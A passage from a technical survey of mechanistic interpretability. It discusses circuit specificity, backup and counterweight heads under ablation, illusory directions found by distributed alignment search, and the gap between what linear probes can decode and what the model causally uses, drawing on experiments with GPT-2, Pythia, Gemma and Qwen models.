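Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific. Circuits of neurons are specific, but they share few neurons from one example to the next. For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and blocks did more damage than removing the same number of random parts of each type, so a researcher who used only that control would have judged these circuits successful.

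The low specificity is partly due to the choice of parts. In the two Gemma models, integrated gradients produced circuits that were more than 93% MLP blocks. Each model has only 26 of these blocks, and an example's circuit has about 23 parts, so circuits for different tasks almost inevitably share most of their blocks. Removing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, and if two removals both reduce accuracy to its lowest possible level, the difference between them is zero regardless of what the circuits do.

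The estimation method also had a surprisingly large influence. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, which is lower than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks.

Some abilities do separate at this level. Ablating the parts that appeared only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also reports that arithmetic circuits don't causally interact with linguistic circuits, even when the language task is to parse sentences about as complex as the arithmetic expressions.

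The closest comparison for a channel is with the features of sparse autoencoders, since neither whole blocks nor single neurons are quite the right unit. Li and Subramani repeated their neuron measurements with these features in Gemma-2-2B. A task lost 28.3% more of its original accuracy when they removed its own features than when they removed another task's, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The features recurred across examples only slightly more often than neurons did, so describing the model with directions did not make its circuits stable across prompts.

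## If removing a channel changes little, is the channel idle?

Suppose a primary head adds 1.0 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. A backup head adds nothing while the primary is working, but adds 0.8 when the primary is removed. Removing only the primary then lowers the lead by 0.2, removing only the backup doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. Testing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters much, although together they account for the full 1.0.

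One example is head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small, the previous-token head at the top of Wang's ranking. Freezing it alone barely affected induction. But when the 24 other heads that share its community with the induction heads were already frozen, freezing it too eliminated another 59 percentage points of the induction gain. Its effect looks small in the intact model only because other heads can supply most of the same information.

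### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for a removed one. The best-documented case is in the IOI circuit, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues listed eight backup name movers besides the three primary ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three primaries lowers the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing primaries and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

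Removing the backups along with the primaries eliminates both the backups' normal contribution and their response to the loss of the primaries. A cleaner test removes the primaries and holds the backups at their outputs from the intact run, which eliminates only the response. This lowers the correct answer's lead by a further 0.57 logits, so the model does rely on that response. But the lead is still about 1.7 logits, so the response of these eight heads isn't the only thing keeping the answer right.

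### Why tests of single components can miss a backup

The same paper proves that a backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. Two other components, b and n, both have an activation of 1, and the output is

output = q + (1 − q) × (activation of b)

In the intact model, the second term is zero. Removing b or n changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to either activation is zero. After the primary set is removed, the output depends entirely on b and still not at all on n. No score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can distinguish b from n.

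The proof assumes a perfectly dormant backup, but the real backups in IOI already contribute something. The proof also does not rule out measurements that relate one component to another. In the intact model, the correlation between the size of a head's outputs and the size of the primary name movers' outputs identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.93.

Conditional co-ablation measures every candidate's effect twice:

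score = effect with the primary set removed − effect in the intact model

An effect's size is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's output probabilities. Subtracting the second effect matters because a head that is equally important in both states isn't a backup. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 passes over the prompts. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads would take far longer and would still miss a backup that responds only after several heads have failed. The method's drawback is that someone has to supply the primary set.

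On IOI, the score identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model and 0.758 for effects measured only after removing the primaries. Even so, only four of the eight backups ranked among the top eight heads, and six ranked in the top 20.

The researchers also checked that this wasn't a response to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change to the output. When they removed one of these sets instead, the AUROC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

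Holding the top eight heads at their intact outputs after removing the primaries caused a drop of 0.90 logits, more than holding the eight documented backups did. So some of the top eight heads that aren't documented backups probably help with the repair too.

IOI is a favourable test because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found the backups by knocking out the name movers. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. The score correlated positively with each head's measured share of the repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method is good for shortlisting heads, but each one still needs a direct test.

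### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many responses to ablation are already present in the intact model, rather than switched on when a component fails, as the word "backup" suggests. A later component may always counteract what an earlier one writes. Removing the earlier component stops this counteraction, which looks as if the later component is compensating for the loss.

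An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these cases because it compares only two points. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore vary the strength of the signal. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer. If the earlier component has activation a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ (a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the activation is halfway between its values on the two prompts, and at λ = −1 it has its value from the other prompt. They call λ the dose.

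Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, though the experimenter doesn't choose it. In the earlier example, the channel is 5 on half the prompts and 7 on their partners. Mean ablation then gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives 1 or −1, depending on the donor. Zero ablation gives 6 or −6, which is far outside the natural range. Two studies that use different replacement values can therefore measure very different amounts of repair in the same component.

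At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later neuron or direction contributes to the right answer. Between −1 and 1 the results roughly follow a line:

contribution = own + γλ

The constant is what the component contributes regardless of the dose. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. If γ is positive, it is a relay, which passes the signal on.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B is an example, on a task of judging whether a statement is true or false. According to the fitted line, its contribution averages about −0.95 logits in the intact model, −0.22 at λ = 0 and +0.51 at λ = −1. An ablation that sets the earlier neurons to their midpoint (λ = 0) would therefore measure 0.73 logits of repair, although the neuron would still oppose the right answer, just less strongly.

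Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later directions had a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had selected the directions because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for other components. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A curve predicted them more accurately, so the evidence supports a smooth response without a threshold, but not an exactly linear one.

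A smooth response doesn't show that a component was already doing something before the ablation. In the proof above, removing the dormant backup has an effect of 1 − q, which is also linear and is zero in the intact model. The Gemma neuron is different because its contribution is already clearly negative at λ = 1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only under ablation.

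The same experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small varied the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were documented backup heads. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, while the next steepest was −0.127. Head 10.7 is a copy-suppression head, which attends back to the name the model is about to predict and lowers its logit, so it has less to suppress when the name movers write less.

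Head 11.10 did not follow the line at first. When the researchers varied head 10.7 together with the two name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. Head 10.7 had been masking most of this response, so one counterweight's response can depend on another counterweight.

The weights partly predict these slopes. For the ten later heads, the composition score between the name movers' output and a head's queries had a rank correlation of 0.818 with the size of the head's slope. For keys and values, the correlations were −0.249 and −0.261. This makes sense because the name movers write the predicted name at the final position, where it enters the later heads' queries and affects where they attend. But ten heads is a small sample, and because the score has no sign, it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

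### How much of the repair is released suppression?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair on IOI into parts:

loss in the lead = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − normalisation effect

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contribute most to retrieving the right name led to a repair of 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads that suppressed less, and 0.51 came from the "backup response", which is the net change in all other heads and MLPs. Copy-suppression counterweights therefore explain about a third of the repair. Counterweights as a whole may explain more, because some of the other heads and MLPs could be counterweights too. Neither paper determines how much of the repair comes from components that were inactive before.

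Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models after removing heads that made a similar total contribution in each. They then repeated the removal while holding the responding heads at the outputs they had before the removal. The table gives averages in logits, and a negative loss means the correct name's lead grew.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, free to respond | Loss, backups held | Loss, backups and suppressors held |
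| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads causes a substantial loss when the responding heads are held fixed, but an ordinary ablation would suggest that the heads are useless or slightly harmful. In the larger models, an ordinary ablation already shows most of the loss, partly because their copy-suppression heads suppress less in the intact model, which leaves less suppression for the ablation to release. Single ablations may therefore be less misleading in larger models, at least for this task.

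Holding a head's output also changes what later components receive, so the held figures don't exactly measure what the removed heads contribute. In Pythia-2.8B, this effect makes the loss twice the contribution removed.

### When the contribution really is small

A removal can also change little for reasons other than redundancy. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's layer-9 activations at the last token of IOI prompts. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name. Removing one such feature lowered the right name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature's name was the answer, and by almost nothing otherwise. With fifteen of these features removed at once, the model still got 98.4% of the prompts right, and the average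 lead fell only from 3.71 to 3.33.

This experiment doesn't test Munigety's conclusion that the network has redundant pathways. Each feature is specific to one name, so at most a few of the fifteen matter on any prompt. When the average lead is 3.7 logits, losing 0.67 will rarely change the answer, whether or not anything compensates. The fifteen features also explain only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder, so much of the information about the name may be in features that weren't removed. A better joint test would remove every feature that carries one name, on prompts where that name is the answer.

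Across ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when removed (correlation −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. For the "Jane" feature, the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16 logits. Rewording the sentences reduced the average effect of removal by more than half, although the features stayed active. A small effect on one set of prompts may therefore not indicate how much a feature matters on another.

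### Many circuits for one task

Redundancy also makes the results of circuit searches arbitrary. If either of two connections can do the same job, a search that prunes every connection that seems dispensable will keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches, only 21–27% of the connections in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of prompt. Yet circuits worked about equally well on each other's prompts, with average accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 in the five models. Removing an entire circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. The model therefore depends on something in each circuit, but not necessarily on every connection.

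Keeping only the connections that every circuit shares doesn't solve the problem, because this overlap can omit both connections when two are interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five token conditions recovered 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those shared by most conditions were nearly sufficient.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits by penalising the reuse of connections from an earlier result. They found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, sharing only 96. When they set all other connections to zero, each circuit ranked the right name first on every prompt. They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in the intact model, unlike backups that respond only to damage.

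Another of their results makes me doubt this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. An independent second mechanism should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. A search through more than 32,000 connections may well assemble a solution the model never uses if the circuit only has to rank one name above another. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method, circuits for IOI overlapped by as little as 6% if they only had to get the name right, but by at least 34% if they had to match the model's full output.

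Their smallest circuit may be a solution of this kind. Its three connections lead from the embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit alone gets 86.7% of the prompts right. Without any input to its queries or keys, head 10.7 presumably attends about equally to every token and lowers the logit of each word in the prompt. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice, leaving the correct name with the higher logit even without any name movers.

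Removing any one of these three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This shows that single removals can mislead, but the result is hard to interpret. The three connections form a chain, and removing one should already block it, so removing a second must lower accuracy through other paths. The result doesn't show that the three connections are substitutes for each other.

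### Which claims of necessity survive?

If removing a channel does much more damage than removing matched controls, redundancy doesn't undermine the claim that the model depends on that channel, because a full substitute would have prevented the damage. If removing it does little damage, the model can work without it when the rest of the model is free to respond to the removal, but the channel may still be doing something in the intact model.

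Two joint tests can help decide whether the channel is idle. The first removes the channel while holding any later components that might respond to the removal at the outputs they had in the intact model. In the example at the start of this section, removing the primary while holding the backup at its intact output of zero reduces performance by 1.0 instead of 0.2. A drop in this test shows that the channel was contributing, but not whether a backup or a counterweight had been hiding its contribution.

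The second test removes the channel together with its likely substitutes and compares the damage with the damage from removing only the substitutes. The difference shows how much the channel matters when the substitutes are gone. Conditional co-ablation and coupling scores can suggest which substitutes to try. Both tests need the same controls as a single ablation, because holding many components fixed or removing them can do damage for unrelated reasons.

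When the channel is a single direction, a substitute may be another component that writes the same information along that direction. Removing the direction from the reader's input then removes both copies. The information may also reach the reader along a different direction, like the second copy of the token's position that five early heads write in GPT-2 small. Removing one direction then leaves the other copy intact, so a joint test has to remove both directions.

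## Can an intervention work through a direction the model does not normally use?

An intervention along a direction can change the model's answer even if the model never uses that direction to carry information, so an unused channel can look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion and found examples in GPT-2 (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Self-repair can cause the opposite error by making an important channel look unused.

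### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *a* and *b*, and neither carries information to the output. Coordinate *a* is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but no later component reads it. Later components read *b*, but *b* is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues call directions like *a* "disconnected" and directions like *b* "dormant".

Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, from an input with activation (1, 0) into an input with activation (−1, 0). The patch replaces the component along v and keeps the rest:

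(−1, 0) + [v · (1, 0) − v · (−1, 0)] v = (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1)

Coordinate b is now 1, a value it never takes naturally, so the output changes. Patching the other way gives (0, −1). The output therefore follows whichever input supplied the patch, just as it would if the diagonal represented the difference between the inputs. Patching a alone, b alone or both together would leave the output unchanged.

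Directional ablation has the same problem. Projecting out the diagonal turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), so b moves half as far as it did under the patch. Replacing the component along v with its average instead of zero makes no difference if the two kinds of input are equally common, because that average is already zero. Random directions are a weak control here too. A better check is to remove a and b separately and then together. If the output changes only when the diagonal is removed, the effect comes from mixing the two.

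For a direction at angle α from the a axis, the patch moves b by cos α sin α times the difference in a. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the direction with the strongest effect will tend to find an equal mixture of a and b.

### The evidence from GPT-2

The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, and the output matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which changes to the activations have no effect on the residual stream. The neurons respond to whatever is in the stream, so information can appear in the null space without affecting the MLP's output. The output matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, including one that a later head reads but this MLP does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find an illusory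 direction in most MLPs between a writer and its reader.

Researchers tested the MLP in layer 8 on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, at the final token. This MLP sits between the inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier interventions had shown that it contributes little. To find a direction, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches by gradient descent for a subspace where patching changes the answer as intended. They patched in activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. They ran DAS once on the MLP's neurons and once on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested the resulting directions on sentences with new names and a new template.

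They also computed a third direction without any training, the one to which the name movers' choice between the two names is most sensitive. The patching scores of Merullo and colleagues' inhibition channel came fairly close to this direction's scores. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the correct name's average lead that the patch removed, then the percentage of cases in which the model switched to the other name.

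| Part patched | DAS, MLP neurons | DAS, residual stream | Attention gradient, residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direction | 46.7 / 4.2 | 140.7 / 74.8 | 111.5 / 45.1 |
| Its readable part | 13.5 / 0.2 | 127.5 / 63.1 | 106.5 / 40.6 |
| Its null-space part | 0 / 0 | 13.9 / 0.4 | 2.2 / 0 |
| The whole activation | −8 / 0 | 123.6 / 54.8 | 123.6 / 54.8 |

The readable part of a direction is the part outside the null space. For the MLP, the relevant null space is that of its output matrix. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the null space of the three name movers' queries there.

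The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, even though that part has no effect on its own. The null-space part distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the readable part. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the correct answer. The two residual-stream directions kept nearly all of their effect when reduced to their readable parts.

Next, the researchers ran DAS on an MLP with random weights. They took the change that the patch caused in this MLP's output and added it to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction had an even larger effect than the original one. So such a direction can exist whatever the MLP has learned, as long as the MLP sits between the right components.

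The same pattern held for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching only the direction's readable part, or the entire MLP activation, had almost no effect.

In a related experiment, Makelov and colleagues approximated the edits made by ROME, a method for editing facts that adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. They used the formula for directional ablation but let v have any length. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35, but it had almost no effect once they removed the null-space part of v. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Other researchers had already observed this without knowing why it happened.

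### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching one direction can do more than patching the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. To first order, a patch along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number. In the example with two coordinates, Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1). Patching along the diagonal has an effect of 1, patching along the other diagonal has an effect of −1, and patching the whole activation has no effect.

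The largest effect that any direction can have on a single pair of inputs is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

Suppose two inputs' activations differ by Δ, and the output depends linearly on the activation with weights w. Unless w and Δ point the same way, patching along some single direction changes the output more than patching the whole activation does. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching only along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 1.207. A training objective that rewards larger effects will select this direction over Δ, although it represents the difference between the inputs less cleanly.

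Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS directions with full patches at the last layer's output at the final token, where patching everything reproduces the other input's answer exactly. On film reviews, a DAS direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects. So the residual-stream direction's higher score than the full patch on IOI (140.7% against 123.6%) shouldn't count as evidence that the direction isolates name position especially well.

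Patching the whole MLP is a useful reference because it involves no training, but a result near zero doesn't prove that every direction in the MLP is unused. The MLP could contain two real signals that cancel, and patching along only one of them would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP between a writer and a reader, and because random weights produce the same effect.

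### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their first objection is that the null-space test can reject a direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

Wu and colleagues show this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. Patching along the diagonal of the first two changes the output exactly as patching the third does. Wu and colleagues split the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a readable part (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that the readable part keeps only 20% of the effect,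 so patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and when the readable part is rescaled to that length, it gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector, but they wrongly expect this to make the result worse. Their objection still stands, because the illusory diagonal also passes the rescaled test. The network has only one output and therefore only one readable direction, so the rescaled test patches along it in both cases. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and does better than the genuine direction. The null-space test therefore can't define an illusion by itself. It is more informative for the MLP in layer 8, where patching the whole component also failed.

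The second objection is that in a distributed representation, where a variable is spread over many neurons, a direction that accurately describes how the activations vary may have a large null-space part. This is because natural activations vary in the null space too, and nothing in training prevents it. In the small network, rotating the hidden coordinates can turn the supposedly illusory diagonal into the coordinate that carries x without changing the network's function. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x − x + x, where the choice of which x to call the copy is arbitrary.

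Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. But in a transformer, a rotation that made the layer-8 direction genuine would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. They argue that the functions of heads and MLPs differ enough for the boundaries between them to matter. This seems reasonable for research on channels, which tries to identify which component writes a signal and which reads it.

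Wu and colleagues also question the evidence, because the MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so removing almost half of the lead through one of them is a large effect. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce one answer. These experiments show that such directions exist, but they provide little evidence about what DAS finds when it has to generalise.

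Researchers agree on the measurements but still disagree about what a successful patch is evidence for. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, DAS switched 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The MLP result supports the claim that this direction can influence the answer, but not that the inhibition heads communicate with the name movers through it.

### Checks that distinguish the two cases

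For a claim about communication, four checks are useful, and Makelov and colleagues applied versions of all of them to the residual-stream direction:

- **Does the direction vary naturally?** Activations along it clearly separated the two name orders. For a mixed direction, the readable part has to vary too.
- **Does the writer write it?** Of all the heads and MLPs, only the inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it for the two orders. The MLP in layer 8 began to do so only after the patch.
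- **Does the reader read it?** Its cosine similarity with the attention gradient was 0.78. It also had 91% of its length in the 192 dimensions that the name movers' queries respond to, compared with about 50% for a random direction.
- **Does the null-space part matter?** Removing it reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Checking whether a patched activation looks natural isn't enough to tell whether the intervention works through a hidden pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often produce unnatural activations. Some of these are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways, and the paper doesn't offer a general way to tell them apart.

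Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested intervention methods by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", DAS readily used pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual range, and 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them.

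Two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying patches whose success depended on a planted pathway, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Those patches tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. A better method was to hold later neurons within the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82–1.00 when the pathway drove neurons out of range, but fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination of values was unusual.

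In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes depended heavily on them when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using either the direction it would normally find or the one along which activations vary most. The low rate elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases that stayed in range. The measure also covers only MLP neurons, so it could miss a case like the layer-8 direction, whose effect passes through the name movers' attention.

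### Moving a computation to another prompt

A component may pass several causal tests without carrying what its label suggests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Quirke removed heads to see whether the model needed them, and checked whether a simple classifier could read the task from their outputs. In a repair test, Quirke then restored a removed head's original output on the same prompt.

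The last test moved a head's output into a prompt that asked for a different operation. If the head carries "add the hours", moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The test had several controls:

- a source prompt that asks for the same operation as the target, to detect a general transfer of context
- a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation, to detect effects tied to the answer
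- the target prompt's own activation, to check that patching doesn't disturb the model by itself
- a random change of matching size.

Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock times and by at most 0.486 nats on other tasks. For the top head, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving this output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats because it carried over general context from the addition prompt. The same-operation control raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.338 nats, and even impossible answers became more likely.

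The table gives other examples. Repair is the percentage of the damage undone at the prompt's tokens, and the next column is the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

| Model and task | Heads | Repair | Change, nats | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, digits | 1 | 100 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama 3 8B, comparison | 1 | 104 | −0.015 | No answers changed |
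| Mistral 7B, dates | 1 | 102 | +0.001 | No answers changed |
| Mistral 7B, comparison | 5 | 83 | +0.088 | 9.9% of answers changed, but a control was about as disruptive |

Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer. Each task had only 25 questions, and the results have no confidence intervals.

Transfer succeeded in two other settings. A function vector is a direction averaged from worked examples of a task. Adding one to Qwen raised its success rate on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't specify what to do. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the same vector never changed the answer. Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One copy stored the operation compactly in the residual stream. Adding a direction there raised the rate of switching to the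 other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two copies didn't store the operation in this form, so they provided no test of the method.

These successes show that the basic technique works, but not that it would detect a portable signal in the heads of a large model. The failed transfers are therefore weak evidence that no such signal exists. Quirke moved the complete outputs of at most five heads, so everything else those heads write could have masked a narrow channel for the operation. Sen Sharma and colleagues got a criterion to transfer between lists, but they patched the queries of many more heads at once. A head can also be necessary without carrying an instruction, for example if it keeps the numbers in the question available to later layers.

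## Does information that can be decoded from a channel drive the behaviour?

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts some variable from a model's activations. If it works on new examples, the variable can be decoded from one or a few directions in the activations. The variable affects the output only if a later component uses it, and sometimes none does. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of trials in which the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

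Researchers have known for years that information can be decodable from a model without driving its behaviour. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, in which probes scored highly on properties that the model didn't need for its task. But a decodable variable can fail a causal test for several reasons, and only some of them mean that the model doesn't use it.

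### Quotients that the output never reads

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod gives the remainder after division. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digit 15 at both position 0 and position 1. Three models trained from different random starts averaged 99.83% on combinations of N and B that they had not seen.

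The formula suggests computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Linear probes found B^D and the quotient N/B^D in plausible places. At the token that gives D, they explained all of the variance in B^D at layer 0 and 96% of the variance in the quotient at layer 2.

Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from this token with those from a donor prompt. Each donor had a different answer but differed in only one of the three inputs. If the output positions were reading the quotient, changing any input should have affected the answer. Changing N or B never did, but changing D switched the model to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore take only D from this token and get N and B elsewhere.

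They also read the quotient early. Blocking their attention to the token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 2 to 9 reduced accuracy to 91%, and in layers 1 to 9 to 35%. Attention in layer 1 reads the residual stream as it is after layer 0, before the quotient is easiest to decode.

Probes could already recover the quotient fairly well from networks with random weights. Training closed at most a third of the remaining gap. A plain regression on N, B and D explained only half the variance, so even an untrained transformer mixes its inputs in ways that make their ratios easier to decode. Much of the probes' accuracy is evidently a by-product of this mixing.

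The training data may have contributed to this result. Darade and Thorat presented N, B and D in all six orders. In four of them, the token for D comes before N, B or both, so it can't attend to whatever follows it. A model that relied on a quotient computed at D would have failed on those prompts. A model trained on one fixed order might use that quotient. The output positions may also compute a quotient themselves, since the experiments didn't establish how those positions combine the three inputs.

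### Cutting the stream after attention has read it

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets with 20 to 40 bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. In the main models, which have a 64-dimensional stream, the second-layer head puts at least 98% of its attention on that bracket.

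Probes on the stream after the second layer could partly recover two other variables: depth, which is the number of open brackets, and the distance between two tokens in the tree of nested brackets. The probes' predictions had a correlation with the true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the depth direction from the stream did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, the researchers removed subspaces of increasing size and compared the effect with that of removing random ones. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

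| Dimensions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Ablating random subspaces did more damage than ablating the distance directions at every size, so the output depends less on the distance directions than on most other directions in the residual stream at that point.

By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the second-layer head's queries and keys, the head's attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32.

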